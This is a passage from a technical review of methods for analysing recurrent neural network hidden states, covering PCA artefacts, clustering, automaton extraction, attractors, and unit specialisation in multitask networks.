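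Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out the extreme case. In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus a random step:

x(t) = x(t − 1) + ξ(t)

This process has no direction or goal. But with many steps, and many more dimensions than steps, component k holds a share of 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component holds 61%, the second 15% and the third 7%. A researcher who found three quarters of the variance in two components would normally conclude that the data have a simple structure.

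The path along component k is a cosine wave, proportional to cos(πkt/n) at step t of an n-step walk. Over the whole walk, the first component completes half a wave and the second a full one. Plotting one against the other gives a parabola, since cos 2s = 2 cos² s − 1, and plots of higher components have loops and crossings. These figures are Lissajous curves. In a simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the curves matched the formula closely.

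Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein were interested in how a network's weights move during training, and they found that the variances there resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift. Their formulas also cover a walk with a pull toward the origin,

x(t) = (1 − α) x(t − 1) + ξ(t)

which has the same form as the equation for the slow units in the 2020 robot networks, with α = 1/τ. Such units, if fed random input, would behave much like a free random walk over stretches that are short compared with τ. Actual inputs are not random, and a hidden state usually has too few dimensions for the exact formula to hold, so this is a reason for suspicion more than a prediction.

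Smoothness alone can cause similar effects. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), the paper Dyer and Kording's commentary discusses, Shinn applied PCA to smooth signals and to signals that were time-shifted copies of one another, and obtained oscillating components. Very different datasets can therefore produce much the same curves.

This matters for compositional structure when factors appear at different time steps. Suppose a network always names the action first, then the colour, then the object. States from the three steps will lie on different stretches of an arc simply because they come from different times, and colouring the points by word type will show three separate regions. A fairer comparison uses states from the same time step that differ only in one factor, such as the action. If those states separate, smoothness over time can't be the reason. A network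 that really passes through stages may also produce an arc, so an arc alone doesn't prove that the pattern is an artefact.

### Remedies and what they cost

Looking at more components is the easiest remedy. In the worked example, a plot that includes component 3 reveals the missing factor, and that component's variance, 26 times that of a noise component, would have been reason enough to plot it. But ten components make 45 pairs to plot, and Elman's 70 make 2,415. With so many plots, some will separate a factor by chance, so any pattern found this way needs to be checked on new trials. Lampinen and colleagues expect that in realistic tasks, which involve dozens or hundreds of features, the easy features will hide the hard ones in any typical plot.

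Demixed PCA brings in the factor labels. Ordinary PCA compresses the table of states X with a matrix D and rebuilds it with the transpose of the same matrix, choosing D to minimise ‖X − DᵀDX‖² (here each column of X is one state). Kobak and colleagues split X into a sum of averages, with a part for each factor, parts for interactions, and noise. For every part X_φ they look for a matrix D_φ to compress the full data and a separate matrix F_φ to rebuild only that part:

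minimise ‖X_φ − F_φ D_φ X‖²

For the third factor of the worked example, the target X_φ is a table in which every state is +0.5 or −0.5 along the third axis. The target excludes the larger shifts, so the method finds the axis that PCA ranked third.

Demixed PCA can find only the factors that a researcher has labeled. With many units and few trials, it can also fit chance patterns in the sample, so Kobak and colleagues penalize large weights and set the strength of the penalty by testing on held-out data. The averages separate factors cleanly only if the combinations are balanced. If bananas always move left in the data, the average for "banana" includes whatever the network encodes about leftward movement. Even when each factor has a clear axis, the code may not be additive, because the interaction between factors has a separate term that may be large.

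Sparse component analysis works without labels. It starts from a gap in PCA: even when the first two components span the right plane, any rotation of the axes within that plane rebuilds the data equally well. Zimnik, An, Ames and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse component analysis*, choose among such axes by preferring components that are inactive most of the time. If Z holds the components' activity over time and V translates it back into the activity of the neurons, the method minimises, apart from constant offsets and optional weights,

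‖X − ZV‖² + λ₁ Σ|Z| + λ₂ ‖VVᵀ − I‖²

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, and the third keeps the directions close to perpendicular so that one process does not split into several near-copies. In recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys reaching for targets, three of eight components were active mainly before the movement, three around the movement and two while the arm held its position. The ordinary principal components mixed these phases.

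The method depends on processes that are active at different times. Zimnik and colleagues show that if two processes overlap too much, the method may return their shared activity and their difference rather than the processes themselves. The worked example has this problem because its first two factors are present on every trial, at ±3 and ±2. On the correct axes, the average sum of absolute values is 5. Turning the axes until one of them passes through two opposite corners of the rectangle lowers the sum to 4.16, so the penalty favours axes that mix the two factors. The method would suit a network that uses each factor at a different moment, but it is a poor choice for one that must hold an action, an object and a colour in memory together, as the robot networks did before they began to speak.

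Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) makes the most use of the labels. It looks for directions along which the groups lie far apart relative to the scatter within them. This can distort the distances between groups. In an example from Kobak and colleagues, LDA spaces three stimuli equally, even though two of them evoke similar activity and the third evokes very different activity.

LDA can also produce clusters when the labels are random. Suppose 80 trials from a network with 256 units are labeled at random, half A and half B. A direction w that puts every A trial at +1 and every B trial at −1 must satisfy 80 equations with 256 adjustable weights. If the 80 states are linearly independent, an exact solution exists, and the plot shows just two points, one for each label. New trials projected onto the same direction would scatter regardless of their labels. An LDA plot is therefore informative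 only for trials that were not used to choose its axes.

t-SNE uses no labels and no straight axes. It converts the distances around each point into probabilities of being neighbours and then arranges all the points on a plane so that the neighbour probabilities there match as well as possible. For each point it adjusts the range of the neighbourhood so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called perplexity. Dense and sparse regions consequently tend to come out at similar sizes, and the width of a gap on the page is no guide to the distance between groups. At low perplexity only a handful of neighbours determine where a point goes, and chance clumps in a featureless cloud can turn into separate islands.

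t-SNE's focus on neighbours also has advantages. When Lampinen and colleagues applied t-SNE to a network with one easy and one hard feature, the plot showed clusters for both, which a plot of the first two principal components had not. With four easy features, the hard one was again difficult to see unless the points were already labelled by it. Running t-SNE at several perplexities, and on random points with the same covariance matrix as the real states, helps to distinguish clusters that come from the network from those that come from the method.

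## Clusters of hidden states

A clustering algorithm sorts hidden states into groups using all their dimensions, rather than the two or three shown in a plot. The groups depend on the algorithm and its settings, so researchers need to check whether the groups reflect structure in the data.

### Three algorithms

k-means divides the states into k groups, where the researcher chooses k beforehand. It starts from k provisional centres, often k states picked at random. It assigns every state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The boundary between two groups lies halfway between their centres, so the method works best when groups are round and similar in size.

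K-means can cluster the states poorly if its starting centres are badly placed. If the states form eight equally common and well-separated clusters, eight starting centres picked at random from the states fall in eight different clusters only 0.24% of the time (8!/8⁸). A cluster with no starting centre usually ends up sharing one with a neighbour, while k-means splits some other cluster in two. With 64 centres, every cluster gets at least one about 99.8% of the time. Spreading out the starting centres and running the algorithm several times also help.

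DBSCAN doesn't require the researcher to choose the number of clusters, k. Instead, the researcher sets a radius ε and a minimum number of neighbours. A state with enough neighbours within ε starts a cluster, its neighbours join, and the cluster keeps growing through any member that also has enough neighbours. States that don't join any cluster count as noise. Clusters can have any shape. If ε is too large, separate clusters merge, and if it is too small, clusters break up.

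Mean shift clusters states by finding peaks in their density. It centers a window on each state and repeatedly moves the window to the average of the states inside it until the window stops moving. States whose windows stop at the same peak form one cluster. A smaller window produces more peaks, and a small enough one puts every state in its own cluster.

### Scores and null models

The silhouette score measures how well separated the groups are. For each state, let a be its average distance to the other states in its own group, and b its average distance to the states in the nearest other group. Its silhouette is

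s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A value near 1 means the state is much closer to its own group than to any other, 0 means it lies on the border between two groups, and a negative value means it is closer to another group. Researchers usually report the average over all states.

A high average silhouette does not prove that there are clusters, because k-means returns k groups from any data. For example, if points are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, k-means with k = 2 splits them at 0.5. The points have no gap there, but the average silhouette is 0.63, and the split accounts for 75% of the variance.

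A null model for comparison is artificial data that has no clusters but resembles the real data in other ways, such as a bell-shaped cloud with the same mean and covariance matrix as the hidden states. The researcher runs the same algorithm with the same settings on several hundred such clouds. If the real states score higher than nearly all of them, a single bell-shaped cloud is a poor explanation. The states could still lack clusters, for example if they form an unbroken ring. Hidden states from an untrained network can serve as a second baseline, which the 2020 robot study lacked.

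### Extracting automata from clusters

Much of the evidence about clusters in recurrent networks comes from tasks for which researchers know exactly what information a network has to store, such as recognising regular languages. A regular language is a set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. A finite automaton is an abstract machine that reads symbols one at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Its current state and the next symbol determine its next state. For example, it needs two states to track whether a string has contained an even or odd number of ones. Each regular language has a minimal automaton, the one with the fewest states.

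Since around 1990, researchers have tried to recover automata from trained networks. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) describes the usual procedure. The researcher runs many strings through the network, clusters the hidden states, and treats each cluster as a state of the automaton. The researcher then records which cluster follows which for every symbol. States in one cluster sometimes move to different clusters on the same symbol, and a common remedy is to keep only the most frequent transition. Finally, the researcher merges clusters that behave identically. The procedure relies on the "clustering hypothesis", the assumption that hidden states with the same meaning for the task form clusters.

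The method also works on real language data. Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, used k-means to build machines that rewrite one string as another, for instance "run" as "runs". For Cebuano, the extracted machine inflected 86.5% of the test words correctly, the same share as a machine written by experts, but it had 280 states and the experts' machine had 30. The researchers also split any cluster whose members behaved inconsistently, so the result does not show that k-means found the right clusters on its own.

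### A test on 1,350 networks

Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) tested the clustering hypothesis in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*. They chose 59 regular languages, most of them from randomly generated automata, with up to 12 states each. For each language, they trained simple recurrent networks with tanh or ReLU units (ReLU outputs zero for negative input and the input itself otherwise), LSTMs and GRUs, in three sizes and with two copies of each size. Of the 1,416 networks, 1,350 reached at least 80% accuracy. The researchers collected about 10,000 hidden states from each network and labelled each one with the state that the minimal automaton would be in at that point.

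They scored each cluster by its ambiguity, which is based on entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is. If a fraction p(q) of the hidden states in cluster k belong to automaton state q, and the automaton has |Q| states, then

ambiguity(k) = − Σ_q p(q) log_|Q| p(q)

A cluster with only one automaton state scores 0, and an even mixture of all the states scores 1. With four automaton states, a cluster that is 90% one state and 10% another scores 0.23. The overall score is the average across clusters, weighted by cluster size, and a grouping is perfect if it scores 0.

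The table shows how often each method was perfect. Only the linear classifiers, logistic regression and LDA, received the automaton labels. Here n is the number of states in the minimal automaton.

| Method | Networks grouped perfectly | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1,235 (91%) | 8 |
| LDA | 1,003 (74%) | 8 |
| k-means, k = n | 49 (4%) | 8.5 |
| k-means, k = 2n | 209 (15%) | 16 |
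| k-means, k = 4n | 432 (32%) | 33 |
| k-means, k = 8n | 783 (58%) | 67 |
| DBSCAN, ε = 1.5 | 639 (47%) | 99 |
| Mean shift, quarter-size window | 1,296 (96%) | 136 |
| Mean shift, eighth-size window | 1,331 (99%) | 391 |

Mean shift looks best partly because it produced so many groups. To save time, it was run on only a quarter of the data, about 2,500 hidden states per network, and with the smallest window it produced as many as 1,448 groups. A group with only one member automatically has zero ambiguity. The result for the quarter-size window is less trivial because its groups averaged about 18 states, but there were still about twice as many groups as for k-means with k = 8n.

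The first and third rows of the table show that states can be separable without being clustered, since flat boundaries can run through densely occupied space. Logistic regression could separate the automaton states with flat boundaries in 91% of the networks, but k-means with n groups found the same division in only 4%. These networks had far more hidden states than units, so the success of logistic regression was not automatic, as it can be when there are more units than trials.

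k-means clusters can match the automaton's states perfectly even when there are no gaps between them. Suppose points are spread evenly along a line, with the left half belonging to one automaton state and the right half to another. k-means with k = 2 then has zero ambiguity. Ambiguity measures agreement with the automaton, so showing real gaps would also require a silhouette score and a null model. DBSCAN comes closer to a test for gaps, because it would join all the points on that line into one cluster.

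The type of network also mattered. GRUs had the lowest ambiguity, and k-means with k = 8n was perfect in at least three quarters of them. ReLU networks had the highest ambiguity, possibly because their activity has no upper limit, while tanh units can settle near −1 and 1. This ranking may not hold for other tasks and measures. In *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*, Hou and Zhou (2018) counted how many clusters they needed to extract an automaton that detected three zeros in a row with at least 70% accuracy. GRUs needed the most, with an average of 159 compared with 32 for LSTMs, and in three of the five GRU runs even 200 clusters were not enough.

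Muškardin and colleagues also measured ambiguity during training and found that it fell as accuracy rose, with rank correlations of −0.87 for a simple recurrent network, −0.96 for an LSTM and −0.90 for a GRU. Both measures change during training, so the correlations do not show that clustering caused accuracy to rise.

### Why one state can have many clusters

An automaton state may correspond to several clusters. Muškardin and colleagues set the weights of some networks by hand to implement an automaton exactly, with one cluster for each transition (each pair of a state and a symbol). They then added noise to the weights and retrained the networks. Among the 95 networks that reached full accuracy, k-means was perfect in 3 with k = n and in 90 with k = 6n. The failures at k = n therefore do not necessarily mean that the hidden states lacked clusters.

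Training can also leave several clusters with the same meaning. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025), van Rossem and Saxe trained a network to report whether the number of ones so far was odd. Hidden states that required the same outputs on all future inputs often merged during training, but some never did, especially those that followed short strings. The trained network had many more states than the two the task requires, although it behaved exactly like the two-state automaton.

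### Kolen's objection

Kolen's *Fool's Gold* (1993) gave two reasons to distrust automata extracted from clusters. The first is that hidden states that are close together may not be equivalent. Two states of an automaton are equivalent only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Kolen ran a network with three recurrent units from 1,000 starting points inside a ball of radius 0.01, which any clustering algorithm would treat as one group. The points first gave different outputs at the seventh step, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region occupied by the network's activity.

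Second, the result depends on how the observer divides the space. In Kolen's example, points move around a circle at different steady speeds. An observer who records only "left" or "right" gets sequences that fit one class of grammar, but recording the same motion with three regions produces sequences that need a more complex class.

This second objection is weaker if there are real gaps between groups, because moving a boundary within a gap doesn't change which group any state belongs to. Kolen's circle has no gaps. The first objection applies even to tight clusters, and answering it requires evidence about how states move over time.

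### Attractors

An attractor is a state, or a set of states, toward which nearby states move. A single unit is enough to show how attractors create clusters. Suppose that its activity follows

h(t) = tanh(2h(t − 1))

The unit's activity approaches 0.957 from any positive start and −0.957 from any negative start. Near either value, an error shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step. The unit can therefore store one of two alternatives indefinitely, and after a few steps its activity forms two widely separated clusters. If the weight is 0.5 instead of 2, the activity fades to 0 from every start and the stored alternative is lost.

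Discrete memory tends to produce clusters. A network that has to remember one of a few alternatives for a long time must keep small errors from accumulating, and attractors correct those errors. According to Ginn and colleagues, Casey proved in 1996 that a recurrent network that robustly models a regular language must organise its states to match the language's automaton. Memory for a continuous quantity, such as a direction, need not produce clusters. Its states can form an unbroken ring, and correcting errors toward the ring leaves no gaps along it.

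Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, tested whether clusters behave like attractors. They trained networks of 20 tanh units and added noise to each unit's input in proportion to its previous activity. This noise changes a tanh unit's output much less when the output is near −1 or 1 than when it is near 0. Training therefore pushed the active units to these extremes, and the hidden states settled into a few nearly binary patterns.

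In a network trained on Tomita 3, a standard test language, four units were active and the hidden states formed 8 clusters. Merging equivalent clusters gave the minimal automaton, which has 5 states. A network that added numbers in base 4 had 14 clusters, although it only needed to carry a 0 or a 1 from one digit to the next, because its hidden state also reflected the digits it had just read.

The researchers then displaced the hidden states at random and continued the input. Within a few steps, the states returned to the centres of the expected clusters. The networks had trained on strings of at most 100 symbols, but stayed fully accurate on strings of a million. These results answer Kolen's first objection for these networks, but they don't show that ordinary training has the same effect. The noise was added to force units to the extremes, and a typical unit trained without it used the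 whole range from −1 to 1.

A network can produce discrete behaviour without having a separate resting point for each alternative. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) describes networks that imitated random switching between a few hidden conditions. Early in training, their activity settled at a single point, but later it followed orbits sustained by noise in the input. Different parts of these orbits favoured different outputs.

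### From one factor to 216 combinations

The simulated robot task of Eisermann and colleagues has 216 combinations of 4 actions, 6 colours and 9 objects. If a network holds each combination in a distinct and stable state, a perfect clustering algorithm returns 216 clusters, whether or not the code is compositional. Randomly reassigning the cluster centres to the combinations, as in the earlier example with 16 on-off patterns, would almost certainly destroy an additive structure but leave the clusters' sizes, gaps and silhouette score unchanged. The structure is visible only in how the centres are arranged, which tests of additivity measure.

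Both codes can also have attractors. Three separate units like the one above, each storing one two-valued factor, have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 stable patterns at the corners of a cube. A combination that never appeared in training is stable once each unit can store its own factor, so clusters in this network would be compatible with generalization. A different network might learn a separate attractor for each combination in the training data. Its clusters could then prevent generalization by pulling a new combination toward a familiar one.

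The silhouette score also depends on the labels the researcher uses. In the rectangle example, the two actions lie 3 apart and the two objects 1 apart. With many trials at each mean and no scatter, the score is 1 for the four combinations, 0.84 for the two actions and 0.28 for the two objects, which score low because each object consists of two clusters far apart. In the robot task, each colour would be spread over 36 clusters, so a low score for colour would not mean that the network represents colour vaguely.

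Finding 216 clusters without labels is also difficult in practice. Even if the clusters are equally common and well separated, the probability that 216 random starting centres land in 216 different clusters is about 10⁻⁹². Since the researcher knows the combination on every trial, it is more reliable to compute the 216 centres from some of the trials and check whether each remaining hidden state lies closest to the centre for its own combination. This shows whether the combinations are distinct. Comparing the scatter around each centre with the distance to neighbouring centres then shows whether there are gaps between the clusters.

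## Clusters of units

Unit clusters group the columns of the table of hidden states rather than its rows, and they depend on the choice of axes. In the opening example, rotating the rectangle removed its unit clusters but kept its state clusters.

### What a rotation removes

Suppose a researcher multiplies every recorded hidden state h by a rotation matrix Q. The covariance matrix C becomes QCQᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues, and its eigenvectors are Qv_k. Each state also keeps its position on each principal component:

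Qv_k · Q(h − h̄) = v_k · (h − h̄)

The PCA plot is therefore identical. Linear probes also work equally well, since a probe with weights Qw gives the same outputs on the rotated states as a probe with weights w gives on the original ones.

In a network with two units, the stimulus might affect only the first unit in task A and only the second in task B, with a variance of 1 in each case. A 45-degree rotation of the hidden states gives both units a variance of 0.5 in both tasks. Neither unit is specialised any more, although every linear readout works as well as before.

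A researcher can rotate recorded activity in this way, but the network's computation depends on the original axes because the activation function f acts on each unit separately. For a rotation Q, f(Qx) generally differs from Qf(x). A rotated state can also contain negative numbers, which a softplus unit cannot produce. Training can therefore favour some axes over others, depending on the activation function.

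### Twenty tasks in one network

Yang and colleagues took most of their 20 tasks from experiments on animals. In the Go task the network reports the direction of a stimulus, and in the Anti task it reports the opposite direction. In the delayed versions, Dly Go and Dly Anti, the stimulus disappears and the network must remember it. In the decision-making tasks the network picks the stronger of two stimuli. Some of these tasks present each stimulus in two modalities, comparable to motion and colour, and the network must ignore one modality. In the matching tasks the network compares two successive stimuli by direction or category.

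The standard network had 256 recurrent units with softplus activation. Its inputs were a signal to hold still or respond, two rings of 32 units for the stimuli, and 20 rule units, one for each task. The researchers trained it on all the tasks in random order. They then measured how much each unit took part in each task by its task variance,

TV_i(A) = average over j and t of [r_i(j, t) − r̄_i(t)]²

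where r_i(j, t) is the activity of unit i at time t under stimulus condition j, and r̄_i(t) is its average over all conditions at that time. Two units that prefer opposite directions can have the same task variance. A unit that is strongly active throughout a task, but equally so for every stimulus, scores 0. The measure therefore misses units that only signal which task is under way.

The researchers divided each unit's 20 task variances by the largest of them. They ran k-means on these normalized lists for every k from 2 to 30 and kept the k with the highest silhouette score, which gave about 15 clusters in an example network. To test what the clusters did, they cut all the outgoing connections of one cluster at a time. Some of the cuts impaired specific tasks. One cluster mattered for the Anti family of tasks, and two others for decisions based on the first and second modality. Another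 cluster was active both in ordinary decision-making tasks and in versions with a delay between the stimuli, as one would expect if related tasks share units.

For any two tasks, the fractional task variance of a unit is

FTV_i(A, B) = [TV_i(A) − TV_i(B)] / [TV_i(A) + TV_i(B)]

A unit with variances of 0.3 and 0.1 scores 0.5. In the two-unit example above, the units score +1 and −1 before the rotation, and both score 0 after it. Yang and colleagues plotted the distribution of this score for all 190 pairs of tasks and described five typical shapes:

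| Relationship | Distribution of scores | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | Peaks at both ends, few units between | Anti and decision-making |
| Inclusive | Strongly skewed, because one task uses a subset of the other's units | Decision-making within delayed decision-making |
| Mixed | One broad peak around 0 | Decision-making with and without a modality to ignore |
| Disjoint-equal | Peaks at both ends and at 0 | The two tasks that ignore opposite modalities |
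| Disjoint-mixed | Many units in one task only, the rest mixed | Category matching and non-matching |

They also rotated the activity at random and recomputed the scores. The distributions changed clearly, so the specialisation was indeed aligned with the units.

The two tasks that ignore opposite modalities show how clusters can support reuse. One group of units was active mainly in the first task, a second mainly in the other, and a third equally in both. Disabling the first group ruined only the first task, while disabling the shared group impaired all the decision-making tasks. The two task-specific groups selected the relevant modality and passed it to the shared group, which was critical for the decision.

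### Why the activation function matters

Yang and colleagues then trained 256 networks, one for each combination of four activation functions, two architectures, two weight initialization methods, four penalties on weights and four on activity. The activation function had by far the largest effect on the number of clusters. Over 80% of the networks with softplus or ReLU units had more than five clusters, while about 80% of those with tanh or retanh units had two. Retanh replaces the negative outputs of tanh with zero.

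The procedure could not return fewer than two clusters, so those networks may have had no clusters of units. The tanh and retanh results come only from gated networks, a variant of the GRU, because no plain recurrent network with those units learned all 20 tasks. The architecture probably does not explain these results, because it made much less difference among the softplus and ReLU networks.

The ranking was different for state clusters, where ReLU networks did worst in the automaton study by Muškardin and colleagues. The two results do not conflict, because how closely repeated states coincide is unrelated to whether different tasks use different units.

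Yang and colleagues did not explain the effect of the activation function. Driscoll and colleagues offered an explanation after training networks on 15 similar tasks. They computed the variance of each unit separately for each period of a task, such as stimulus, memory and response. Many of these variances were close to zero in networks whose units could not be negative, but not in tanh networks. They argue that a network keeps computations that might interfere with each other in perpendicular subspaces, and that preventing negative activity and penalizing activity together push those subspaces toward the axes of individual units.

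Let u and v be the activity vectors for two computations. They are perpendicular if Σ u_i v_i = 0. If no entry is negative, the terms in the sum cannot cancel, so every term must be zero and no unit can be active in both computations. Tanh units can take negative values, so the terms can cancel. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular although both units are active in both computations.

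On this account, tanh networks have the same functional groups in a rotated form. Driscoll and colleagues support this by correlating the rows of their table, which has one row per task period. If two periods vary along the same direction u, the variance of unit i is proportional to u_i² in both, so the two rows are similar whatever the direction of u. The correlations in tanh networks were similar to those in the other networks. This agrees with Saha and colleagues, who found that a rotation can reveal separable functions in a tanh network. Untrained networks matched the pattern less well, so the inputs alone did not produce it.

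Retanh is the difficult case because the results for it conflict. Its output is never negative, so its units should form clusters if the argument is right, and Driscoll and colleagues list it among the activation functions that gave sparse tables. But most of Yang and colleagues' retanh networks had only the minimum number of clusters. The two groups used different penalties, and a table with many low values need not divide into many clusters, but no one has shown that either fact explains the conflict.

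### Shared dynamical motifs

A cluster of units may contribute to several tasks without performing the same computation in each. Driscoll and colleagues therefore looked at how the hidden state moves. For a constant input, a network has fixed points, which are hidden states that don't change from one step to the next. Fixed points can attract nearby states, as in the one-unit memory described earlier, or repel them. The researchers call a reusable pattern of movement around fixed points a dynamical motif.

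To test whether two tasks share a motif, they blended the two rule inputs, u₁ and u₂:

α u₁ + (1 − α) u₂

They raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and located the fixed points at each step. If the relevant fixed point moved smoothly from one task to the other and kept its stability, they counted the motif as shared. Two tasks that required remembering a stimulus's category used the same pair of attractors. Several tasks that required remembering an exact direction used the same ring of fixed points.

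For one unrelated pair of tasks, the relevant fixed point jumped to a distant location partway along the route from one input to the other. Driscoll and colleagues point out that a different route might have avoided the jump, so the test is better at showing that two tasks share a motif than at ruling it out.

The researchers linked the motifs to units by disabling clusters of units. One cluster was most active when the network had to respond after a delay. Without it, the ring of fixed points no longer turned toward the output during the response, but little changed during the stimulus periods of the same tasks. The clusters matched the motifs only approximately, since the cluster boundaries came from an arbitrary cut-off and the researchers sometimes had to disable two neighbouring clusters together.

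Networks almost ten times as large, trained without noise, still used shared motifs, so the sharing did not depend on a shortage of units. Driscoll and colleagues suspect that it comes from the structure of the tasks, and that the training method may also contribute.

### Adding and subtracting tasks

Yang and colleagues also asked whether the representations of whole tasks combine by addition. They averaged the hidden state at the end of the stimulus period over all stimuli to get one vector for each task. The change from the Go vector to the Dly Go vector was similar to the change from Anti to Dly Anti, as if the network added the same "memory" vector to Go and Anti. In the context-dependent decision tasks, the change from attending to the first modality to attending to the second was also similar with and without a delay. The first pattern recurred across 20 networks and the second across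 40.

The evidence is a plot of four task vectors on their first two principal components. Four points can span three dimensions, so such a plot may not show an interaction. Suppose the vectors are h₁₁ = (1, 1, 0.75), h₁₀ = (1, −1, −0.75), h₀₁ = (−1, 1, −0.75) and h₀₀ = (−1, −1, 0.75). The first two components have variances of 1 each and the third has 0.56, so the plot shows a perfect square. But the interaction, h₁₁ − h₁₀ − h₀₁ + h₀₀, is (0, 0, 3), which is longer than the sides of the square. The consistent arrangement across networks makes chance unlikely, but a neat parallelogram in the plot does not show that the interaction is small.

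The researchers also tested whether the network could perform a task when given a combination of other tasks' rules. During training, each task had its own rule unit, which was set to 1. After training, they set the Anti and Dly Go units to 1 and the Go unit to −1, leaving the Dly Anti unit off, and the network performed Dly Anti well. It failed with other combinations, such as Anti plus Dly Go without subtracting Go. Similar arithmetic worked for one of the delayed decision tasks.

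The reason lies in the input weights. If w_A is the column of W_in that belongs to the rule unit for task A, the composite instruction sends the recurrent units

w_Anti + w_DlyGo − w_Go

If the four columns form a parallelogram, this sum equals w_DlyAnti, and the recurrent units receive the same input as they would from the normal instruction. Yang and colleagues found this kind of arrangement in the weights, although the inputs contained no information about how the tasks were related.

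The arithmetic did not work for the matching tasks. In delayed match-to-sample, the network must judge whether two stimuli have the same direction. The combination "category match plus direction non-match minus category non-match" should have produced this task, but the network could not do it with that instruction. Driscoll and colleagues' later results suggest a possible reason. In their networks, the two category tasks shared a mechanism, but the two direction tasks used largely separate ones, so there may have been no common "direction instead of category" step to add.

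The successful instruction was new, but it was for Dly Anti, one of the 20 training tasks. To test learning of a new task, Yang and colleagues trained networks on Go, Dly Go and Anti before introducing Dly Anti. These networks learned it much faster than networks previously trained on unrelated tasks, and they could do so by changing only the new rule unit's weights.

Driscoll and colleagues obtained a similar result for their MemoryAnti task. Pre-training on two tasks, one that required reversing direction and one that required memory, worked about as well as pre-training on all 14 other tasks. Networks that had learned the memory but not the reversal learned MemoryAnti more slowly. They formed a new mechanism for the stimulus period and reused the old one for memory. All these networks still needed training on the new task, so the experiments support reuse more directly than they support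 compositional generalization.

### Learning tasks one after another

Unit clusters also depend on how freely the weights can change. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues trained ReLU networks on easier versions of several tasks in sequence. Ordinary training tends to overwrite old skills, so in some networks they added a penalty,

c Σ_k Ω_k (θ_k − θ̃_k)²

where θ_k is a weight or other parameter, θ̃_k its value at the end of the previous task, and Ω_k its estimated importance for earlier tasks.

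Both sets of networks learned the tasks in the same order. Without the penalty, the two tasks that ignore opposite modalities again each had their own group of units and shared a third, with three clear peaks in the fractional task variance. With the penalty, most units took part in both tasks and only the central peak remained strong. Networks in which only some connections could change also had a single main peak. Recordings from the frontal cortex of monkeys doing similar tasks showed a broad single peak as well, but they were so noisy that the researchers had to reduce 36 stimulus conditions to four.

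So the absence of unit clusters may reflect the constraints under which a network learned. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (Shan, Sun and Duncker, 2025) approaches sequential learning with two systems, one that infers which computation a task needs and one that carries it out.

### When separate units save energy

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out when it is efficient for each unit to encode a single factor. They started with a linear network whose activity z depends on the factors s:

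z = Ws + b, with z ≥ 0

A linear readout must recover the factors exactly, and the network's squared activity and weights should be as small as possible. The offset b keeps activity from going below zero, but a larger offset uses more energy.

Suppose two uncorrelated factors each range from −1 to 1 with an average of 0, and all the weights are 1. If both factors can be −1 at the same time, a unit that adds them needs an offset of 2, which contributes 2² = 4 to its average squared activity. Two separate units need an offset of 1 each, which contributes 1² + 1² = 2 in total. The remaining penalties are equal, so separate units are better.

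Now suppose the factors are never both −1. For example, (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) could each occur a quarter of the time, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) an eighth of the time each. The factors are still uncorrelated and average 0, but their sum never falls below −1. The mixed unit therefore needs an offset of only 1, and its cost is 1, compared with 2 for separate units.

The general condition covers correlated factors too. With s̄ for the factors after subtraction of their averages (and each factor's sign chosen so that its minimum is no further from 0 than its maximum), every unit encodes at most one factor if, for every mixture w of two or more factors,

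(min w · s̄)² + Σ_{j≠k} w_j w_k ⟨s̄_j s̄_k⟩ > Σ_j (w_j min s̄_j)²

The angle brackets stand for an average over the data. For two factors that take the values ±1 equally often, with correlation c and all four combinations present, the condition reduces to |w₁w₂| + w₁w₂c > 0. This holds unless the correlation is perfect, so even strongly correlated factors can have separate units, provided that the extreme combinations occur.

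Dorrell and colleagues confirmed that removing one critical data point could turn a specialised code into a mixed one. They saw the same trend in ReLU networks that reported which of nine regions of an image contained a lit pixel, and where in that region it was. Removing the corner combinations from the data made the units much more mixed, while removing the diagonal did not. ReLU recurrent networks that learned to imitate other recurrent networks also stayed specialised when the factors were correlated, and became mixed when corners were missing.

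This matters for tests of compositional generalization, because they withhold some combinations from training. If a two-by-two design withholds one combination and the other three are equally common, the condition fails and the theory predicts mixed units. The code would be just as compositional, because an additive code remains additive after linear mixing.

The theory does not apply directly to networks with many tasks. It implies that two variables that are never in use at the same time should share units, because they never take extreme values together. Yet Yang and colleagues found largely separate units for Anti and decision-making tasks. One relevant difference is that the theory has a fixed offset, whereas a rule input can silence a unit in tasks that do not need it. The theory also requires perfect recovery of the factors. When Dorrell and colleagues relaxed this requirement, the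 optimal code ignored very rare combinations.

Analysis of units can also go wrong when a researcher doesn't know about every variable the network tracks. In one experiment, a linear recurrent network was trained to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit encoded one object. A researcher who knew about only two of the objects would find units that seemed to respond to both, although these units encoded only the third.

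### Clusters without task labels and clusters in space

In the multitask studies, rule inputs identify the task on every trial. In a 2025 preprint, *Predictive learning enables compositional representations*, a recurrent network received no such labels and only had to predict the next frames of a visual scene determined by several independent factors, each with its own dynamics. The network formed separate clusters of units, each implementing one kind of dynamics, and competition between the clusters selected the right one based on the sensory input. The network also predicted scenes with new combinations of dynamics. The clusters and this compositional generalization occurred together, but that does not show that the clusters are necessary for it.

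Researchers have also looked for specialised units in other architectures. Sikarwar and Zhang (2023), in *Decoding the Enigma*, trained recurrent networks and transformers on ten working-memory tasks jointly and reported clusters of units specialised for particular tasks.

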